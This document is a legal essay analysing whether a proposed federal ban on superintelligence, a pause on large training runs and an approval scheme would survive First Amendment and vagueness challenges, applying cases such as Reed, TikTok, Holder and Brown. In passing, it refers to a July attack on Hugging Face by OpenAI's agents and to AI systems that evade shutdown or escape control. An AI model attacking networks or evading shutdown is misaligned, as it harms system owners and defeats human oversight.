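In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a law is content-based if it treats speech differently because of its topic, even if the lawmakers had no wish to censor anyone. The case concerned a small church in Gilbert, Arizona, that had no building of its own and put up signs to direct people to its services. The town limited these signs to six square feet and allowed them only from shortly before the service until an hour after it, while political signs could be more than five times as large and stay up for months. The Court warned that a law can also be content-based in a less obvious way, by defining speech "by its function or purpose".

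That warning is a problem for a law about capabilities. "Able to help design a biological weapon" describes a function, but a chatbot performs that function by answering questions on a particular subject.

*City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022) is better for the government. Austin allowed digital signs only if they advertised something on the same site, so two billboard companies couldn't digitise their roadside billboards. An appeals court called this rule content-based because an official had to read a sign to know whether it broke the rule. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the official read the sign only to find out where the advertised business was, and the rule applied in the same way whatever the sign said about that business. But the Court added that a government can't use a sign's function as a stand-in for its subject.

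The bill's provisions look quite different under these two cases:

- The pause depends on the number of operations in a training run. Nobody has to read an answer to count them.
- The main definition of superintelligence compares a system with people across most domains. Evaluators would have to read its answers, but they would be marking them for quality. An excellent essay in favour of the bill and an excellent essay against it would earn the same mark. This is close to *Austin*.
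- The first precursor characteristic, which Reason quotes, is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. An agent that writes code and runs experiments does this by acting. A model could also do it by explaining things to engineers, and a rule that reached such explanations would look more like a rule about a subject.
- The characteristic about weapons is the most exposed, because a model that only answers questions can have it only by writing about weapons.

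For the last of these, the developer would also cite *Chiles v. Salazar*, in which the Supreme Court judged Colorado's law as it applied to a counsellor who only talked. A company whose model has no tools and only answers questions would say that its model, too, only talks.

Sunstein regards a flat ban on certain kinds of AI as content-neutral, and a pause too, so a defender of AI speech can accept intermediate scrutiny for much of the bill. The Regulatory Review's *Are Government Restrictions on AI Constitutional?*, however, suggests that restrictions on AI use may violate the First Amendment because they regulate speech by its content. Salib would reply that a rule can't discriminate against the content of speech if the outputs aren't anyone's speech. If that failed, he would rely on the zoning case about adult cinemas. A capability, on the functional position, is a property of a machine,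 like a car's top speed.

I think Sunstein's answer is right for the pause and probably right for the main definition.

 It is harder to apply to the characteristic about weapons, because evaluators would have to sort a model's answers by subject.

### Does the ban burden speech only incidentally?

A content-neutral law can still raise a First Amendment problem if it mainly burdens speakers. Two Supreme Court decisions from the 1980s illustrate opposite extremes.

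In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), a sheriff's deputy in New York State saw customers having sex in an adult bookshop and heard prostitutes soliciting there. A public health law let the authorities close such premises for a year. The owner objected that closure would stop him from selling books. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment didn't apply, because the sex wasn't expressive, the law covered any building, and the owner could sell the same books somewhere else.

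In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink because it singled out the press and, within the press, a few publishers. The state exempted the first $100,000 worth that a publication used each year, so only a handful of publishers paid anything. One company, which owned the largest papers in the state, paid about two-thirds of the tax's revenue in 1974. The Court ruled against the tax even though it found no sign that Minnesota wanted to punish the company.

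The *Arcara* Court reconciled the cases by explaining that a law against non-expressive activity gets First Amendment review if it has "the inevitable effect of singling out those engaged in expressive activity". The developer would argue that the pause does this, because its threshold spares all but a few very large companies, as Minnesota's exemption did, and most of the systems they train at that scale produce text, images and speech.

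The government would answer that the threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations. It would apply equally to a huge model that predicts protein folding or one that only steers robots, and it exempts smaller models because Congress considers them less dangerous. *Minneapolis Star* leaves room for this reply because it lets the government treat the press differently when some special characteristic of the press justifies it. The sponsors' reasons, such as the July attack by OpenAI's agents, don't apply to newspapers.

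A developer could also argue that the bill abolishes a whole medium. In *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled for Margaret Gilleo, who had put a small sign in her window calling for peace in the Gulf despite a St. Louis suburb's ban on nearly all signs at private homes. The Court didn't decide whether the ban was content-based. It ruled for her because people had no good substitute for a cheap sign that also showed where they lived. AI users would still have substitutes because, according to The Standard's account, the pause leaves already public models online and lets anyone train smaller ones. The argument would be stronger against the ban on precursor characteristics if that ban removed the chatbots people use now.

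The Lawfare article compared California's SB 1047 to a ban on outdoor fires, much as the *Arcara* Court reasoned about the public health law. Barthold instead relies on the ink tax, treating limits on AI models as *Minneapolis Star* cases. The Supreme Court hasn't said how to choose between the two approaches, and in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) it admitted that it "has not articulated a clear framework" for laws on non-expressive activity that fall more heavily on speakers. It assumed that the First Amendment applied and moved on to the next step. A trial judge who wanted to avoid choosing could easily do the same with the bill.

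### How recent decisions changed intermediate scrutiny

In *TikTok*, the Court then applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. Five months later it applied the same test in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* and upheld Texas's age-check law. Benesch's *Supreme Court 2025* (2026), a law firm's summary, takes the two decisions as a sign that content-neutral rules with incidental effects on speech will probably survive. FIRE, which opposes most such rules, also says the Court twice deferred to government regulation of online expression.

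*Paxton* is the more surprising of the two, because the Texas law applied to websites according to how much sexual material they carried, which sounds content-based. The Court nonetheless held, as Constitutional Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Upholds Texas Age-Verification Law* (2025) explains, that the law burdened adults only incidentally, because Texas was keeping the material from children, who have no right to it.

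The government would like to extend this reasoning to AI but faces two obstacles. First, adults could still visit the Texas websites after showing identification, whereas nobody could use a banned model. Second, the reasoning depends on some group having no right to the material. Adults may generally read about virology, so a rule on what a model tells them about viruses involves no such group. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Traps Itself in Muddy First Amendment Standards* (2025) argues that the holding probably applies only to obscene content. If so, the bill's defenders could use little of it beyond the wording of the test.

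*Chiles*, decided in March 2026, pointed the other way. The lower courts had upheld Colorado's law as a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally, according to *The First Amendment in Therapy*. Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, agreed with them. The majority found that the law restricted Chiles's speech because of the view she expressed. The AI bill doesn't favour a view, so the decision leaves much unsettled for AI. Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* quotes a remark from the case that a viewpoint-neutral law would "raise a different and more difficult question".

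Together, the decisions make it more useful to the government for a law's burden on speech to count as "incidental", but harder for a rule that depends on what somebody says to qualify. The pause is easier to defend after *TikTok*, while the characteristic about weapons is more vulnerable after *Chiles*.

Governments sometimes lose under intermediate scrutiny. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), Massachusetts kept people 35 feet away from the entrances of abortion clinics, which stopped Eleanor McCullen from talking quietly to patients. The Supreme Court found the law content-neutral but struck it down because the state hadn't seriously tried measures that would burden less speech, such as prosecuting people who blocked the doors. A developer would argue that Congress had likewise gone straight to a pause without trying mandatory testing or security rules. Landes points out in *Congresswoman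 Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the Trump administration has relied on voluntary commitments by companies instead of binding safety rules. The government could reply that a state can try milder measures against blocked doorways without risking lasting damage, but Congress can't safely do the same with a system that might escape control.

### Is federal approval a prior restraint?

A law that forbids something and punishes violations afterwards usually isn't a prior restraint, even if the penalty deters everyone. The pause and the permanent ban are therefore easier to defend on this point than the approval scheme that would follow, even though the scheme sounds milder.

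In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing*, a case about newspaper boxes, the city argued that because it could have banned the boxes altogether, it could let the mayor decide who got a permit. The Court rejected this argument because a total ban would affect every newspaper, and the owners would fight it together, whereas a mayor with unlimited discretion could reward friendly papers and refuse hostile ones. An official who approves AI models could likewise refuse one whose output insults the president.

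*Lakewood* also limits who can bring this sort of challenge. The permit law must be connected closely enough to expression, or to conduct commonly associated with it, to create a real threat of censorship. The Court contrasted permits for newspaper boxes with building permits, which a city could in theory use against a newspaper's printing plant but which are rarely an effective means of censorship. On the functional position, approval of a model is like a building permit, while on the broad-protection position it is like a permit to publish. Salib would put it between the two, because a model is a tool that people use to speak, among other things.

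Mark and Scher imagine requiring approval at three stages: before training, before a company releases the weights, and before it offers access over the internet. Approval before training is the most like a building permit, because the model has not yet produced any output that officials could object to. By the last stage, officials would have read many of the model's answers, and the developer would have its strongest case for the safeguards that courts require of speech licences. The bill's sponsors could reduce the risk of a successful challenge by fixing the standard for approval in the statute and setting a deadline for the new department's decisions.

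An order to disable a model that people already use would be even more vulnerable. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), a state court had shut down a Minneapolis newspaper as a public nuisance after the paper accused officials of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court reversed, and the case is still the usual starting point for objections to such orders. *Near* would be of little help to the company if the department disconnected a chatbot because it had attacked a computer network, but it would be close to decisive if the reason was what the chatbot told people about vaccines and the court treated those answers as speech.

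The "corporate death penalty" raises a related problem. Ferris Alexander owned more than a dozen adult bookshops and cinemas in Minnesota. After a jury convicted him of selling a few obscene magazines and tapes, the government took his businesses and nearly $9 million, and destroyed the stock, most of which nobody had found obscene. In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court held that this wasn't a prior restraint, because he was free to open another shop the next day. That reasoning supports forfeiture under the bill, and perhaps the destruction of an illegal model, but not taking away a company's permission to operate or barring an employee from the industry for ten years, because the company and the employee wouldn't be free to start again.

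### How much proof does the government need?

The government would have to defend the permanent ban with evidence about a machine that, by most accounts, nobody has built. How much evidence it would need depends on which legal test the court applies.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to California's ban on selling violent video games to children, and required the state to identify an "actual problem" that the law would solve. California relied on psychological studies. In one, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete the word "explo_e" with a "d" than with an "r". The Court found that the studies showed a correlation at best, and that the effects were about as large as those of watching cartoons. California argued that a legislature may make a reasonable prediction when the science is uncertain.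 The Court replied that intermediate scrutiny allows this leniency, but that under strict scrutiny the state bears the risk of uncertainty and "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

A developer would quote that sentence often. Even the bill's supporters speak of uncertainty. Endorsing the bill, an OpenAI safety researcher said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. That uncertainty is a sensible reason for caution, but it isn't the sort of proof *Brown* required.

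The government would answer with *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010).

A human rights group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, how to settle disputes peacefully under international law and how to petition the United Nations. A federal law made it a crime to give such groups training or expert advice. The government argued that the law regulated conduct, but the Court applied a demanding test because the group would have broken the law by communicating a message. The Court still upheld the law by six votes to three. It accepted the government's judgment that even peaceful help frees resources for violence and lends the group legitimacy, and it said the government need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" in matters of national security.

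*Holder* is the best precedent for a safety law that has to pass something like strict scrutiny, but its circumstances were different from the bill's. The terrorist groups in that case had already killed people, the law applied only to help that people coordinated with them, and Congress and the State Department agreed about the danger. Common Dreams reports that President Trump has said the country will encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". If Congress passed the bill over his veto, a judge asked to respect the political branches' expertise would find that they disagreed, though a later president could side with Congress.

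The Lawfare article is more optimistic, suggesting that the capabilities covered by California's SB 1047 would almost certainly fall within the kinds of very dangerous speech that the Supreme Court lets governments restrict, such as help for foreign terrorists. But in *Holder*, the Court reviewed the law against such help closely and upheld it on the evidence, without removing that help from the First Amendment's protection. The government would therefore still have to present evidence.

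*TikTok* shows how much easier it is for the government to justify a law under intermediate scrutiny. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to use the app for spying, and the government had no public proof that it had done so. But the Court deferred to Congress because lawmakers often have to forecast events without complete evidence. The government had also defended the law as a way to stop China from secretly manipulating what Americans see, which is much closer to a concern about content. The Court relied on the data justification because it thought Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone. A government defending the bill could likewise rely on the risks of break-ins and loss of control, and say little about what models tell people.

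The government has stronger evidence for some provisions than for others. For the characteristic about cyberattacks, it can cite the July attack on Hugging Face. For automated AI research, it could cite METR's November 2026 estimate. According to Reason, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was used in the research. This shows that AI is speeding up AI research, but not that disaster will result. For the permanent ban, the government would have to rely on experts' predictions and on extrapolation from existing systems.

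A challenger would also question whether the ban would work, since laboratories abroad could continue their research. In *Brown*, the Court faulted California's law partly because children could still see violence elsewhere. The sponsors' summary partly anticipates this objection, since Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence anywhere.

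### Could a court strike down the whole law?

*Moody v. NetChoice* makes it difficult for a developer to get an entire statute struck down, and this part of the decision is binding, unlike the remarks about editorial judgment. Ordinarily, a plaintiff who challenges a whole law (a facial challenge) has to show that it would be unconstitutional in every case. A First Amendment plaintiff only has to show that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional compared with its legitimate ones. But the court has to work out everything the law covers before it can compare them. In *Moody*, the parties had argued mostly about Facebook's and YouTube's main feeds, and nobody had examined whether the Florida and Texas laws also covered services such as Gmail's spam filter or payments on Venmo, or what would follow if they did. Justice Kagan wrote that the trade group had made its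 case harder by choosing to attack the laws as a whole.

The comparison would favour the government in a challenge to the bill. The bill could legitimately be applied to agents that break into networks, systems that evade shutdown, and models that run industrial equipment. Even someone who thinks the First Amendment fully protects chatbots' essays would have to weigh those essays against these legitimate applications. Nobody could list the permanent ban's applications, because nobody knows what people would do with a superintelligence.

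A developer would do better to challenge one provision as it applies to one model, such as the ban on fine-tuning a public chatbot to make it more even-handed about elections. If the developer won, it could keep working on that chatbot. Courts would usually leave the rest of the law in force if it could work without the invalid part.

Under the functional position, the developer has no First Amendment claim, so it would also lose the easier rule for facial challenges that applies to such claims.

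### Is the definition too vague?

Vagueness is a separate objection based on due process, so it doesn't depend on whether AI outputs are speech. A criminal law has to be clear enough for people to know what it forbids, and it has to give police and prosecutors some standard to follow. Courts are stricter when a vague law might deter speech.

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is the most useful case for a challenger. A federal law gave long sentences to people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies, including any crime that "involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Samuel Johnson got 15 years partly because he had once possessed a sawn-off shotgun. Judges had to imagine a typical version of the crime, estimate its risk, and decide whether that risk was serious enough. After years of inconsistent decisions, the Supreme Court held that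 the quoted wording was too vague.

The bill requires something similar. According to Reason, it defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Experts disagree about which abilities could do that, so a jury would have to predict the future of a technology. But the bill also lists six characteristics. If a prosecutor has to prove one of those, the general phrase matters much less, and the question becomes whether each item is clear. "Greatly accelerate" isn't very clear. Reason also reports that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it, though Casar says it is the bill's main target.

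*Holder* helps the government here too. The human rights group argued that "training" and "expert advice" were vague, and the Court replied that the group's plans plainly fell within those terms. Somebody whose conduct a law clearly covers can't object that the law might be unclear for other people. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If a court accepted that description, a leading laboratory would struggle to claim that it didn't know whether the law covered it. A small company whose model helps programmers debug their code could make that claim more plausibly.

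The criminal penalties for reckless violations make the problem worse for that company, though the need to prove recklessness offers some protection. A developer is reckless if it knows of a serious risk and ignores it, so one that tests its model carefully and finds nothing probably isn't reckless. But models sometimes have abilities that nobody found in testing. Sunstein mentions in a footnote that a restriction that designers and programmers find very hard to obey could raise "novel First Amendment questions", since companies might withhold a lot of harmless output to be safe.

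The pause has almost none of these problems, because its threshold is a specific number, 10<sup>25</sup>. The main definition of superintelligence is somewhere in between. "Most domains" leaves open what a domain is and which people to compare the system with, and a court would want the department's rules to answer both questions before anyone went to prison.

### The bill, provision by provision

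The table applies the published positions to the bill. It isn't a prediction by the scholars who hold them, most of whom wrote before the bill existed.

| Provision | Broad-protection position | No-speech position | Functional position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Intermediate if the definition is content-neutral; strict on Paradis's view of language models | A legitimate reason, or intermediate if outputs are tools for speaking | Rational basis |
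| Ban on systems that can help design weapons | Strict for a model that answers questions | A legitimate reason, or intermediate | Rational basis |
| Ban on systems that can hack, evade shutdown or automate AI research | Intermediate at most for what a system does; strict if the rule reaches explanations | Rational basis for what a system does; otherwise as for weapons | Rational basis |
| Pause above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Intermediate; strict on Paradis's view | Rational basis for training; intermediate for the loss of a tool | Rational basis |
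| Federal approval before release | Strict if approval depends on answers, otherwise intermediate, with safeguards for speech licences | A legitimate reason, or intermediate | Rational basis |
| Order to disable a public model | The strictest review if the reason is what it tells people; intermediate if the reason is what it does | A legitimate reason, or intermediate | Rational basis |

### Which answers would change the result?

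The long dispute over whether outputs are anyone's speech may not matter much for the pause. Sunstein's approach leads to intermediate scrutiny, and so does Salib's if models are tools for speaking. Under either approach, a court would ask whether Congress had burdened substantially more speech than necessary. After *TikTok*, the government would have a good chance of winning if the pause had a realistic end and allowed changes that don't add dangerous abilities. Only a court that went as far as Paradis would apply a test the pause would probably fail.

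The dispute matters most for the characteristic about weapons. If a model's answers are protected speech and the rule is content-based, the government needs the kind of proof it lacked in *Brown*, unless a court extends *Holder* to a domestic company that offers its model to everyone. If the answers are nobody's speech, a sincere wish to prevent an epidemic may be enough. Whether the provision survives could therefore depend on whether the answers are speech, which no appeals court has decided.

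Whether training is speech under *Sorrell* would rarely decide the case by itself, because the ban on deployment gives challengers another basis for suing. Showing that AI is a medium of expression would not help a developer much either, as long as people can still use other models. Under any of the three positions, a court could strike down parts of the ban on precursor characteristics as vague, but Congress could fix this by rewriting the definitions.

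Casar has already suggested a narrower law, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. Reason reports that, in an interview released on 11 November, he said it would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract some Republicans. Such a law could omit the characteristic about weapons, which gives developers their best argument that Congress is regulating the content of answers. It could forbid companies to let AI systems design and train their successors without human control, a restriction defined by what a system does. It would still need the definition that the current bill lacks.
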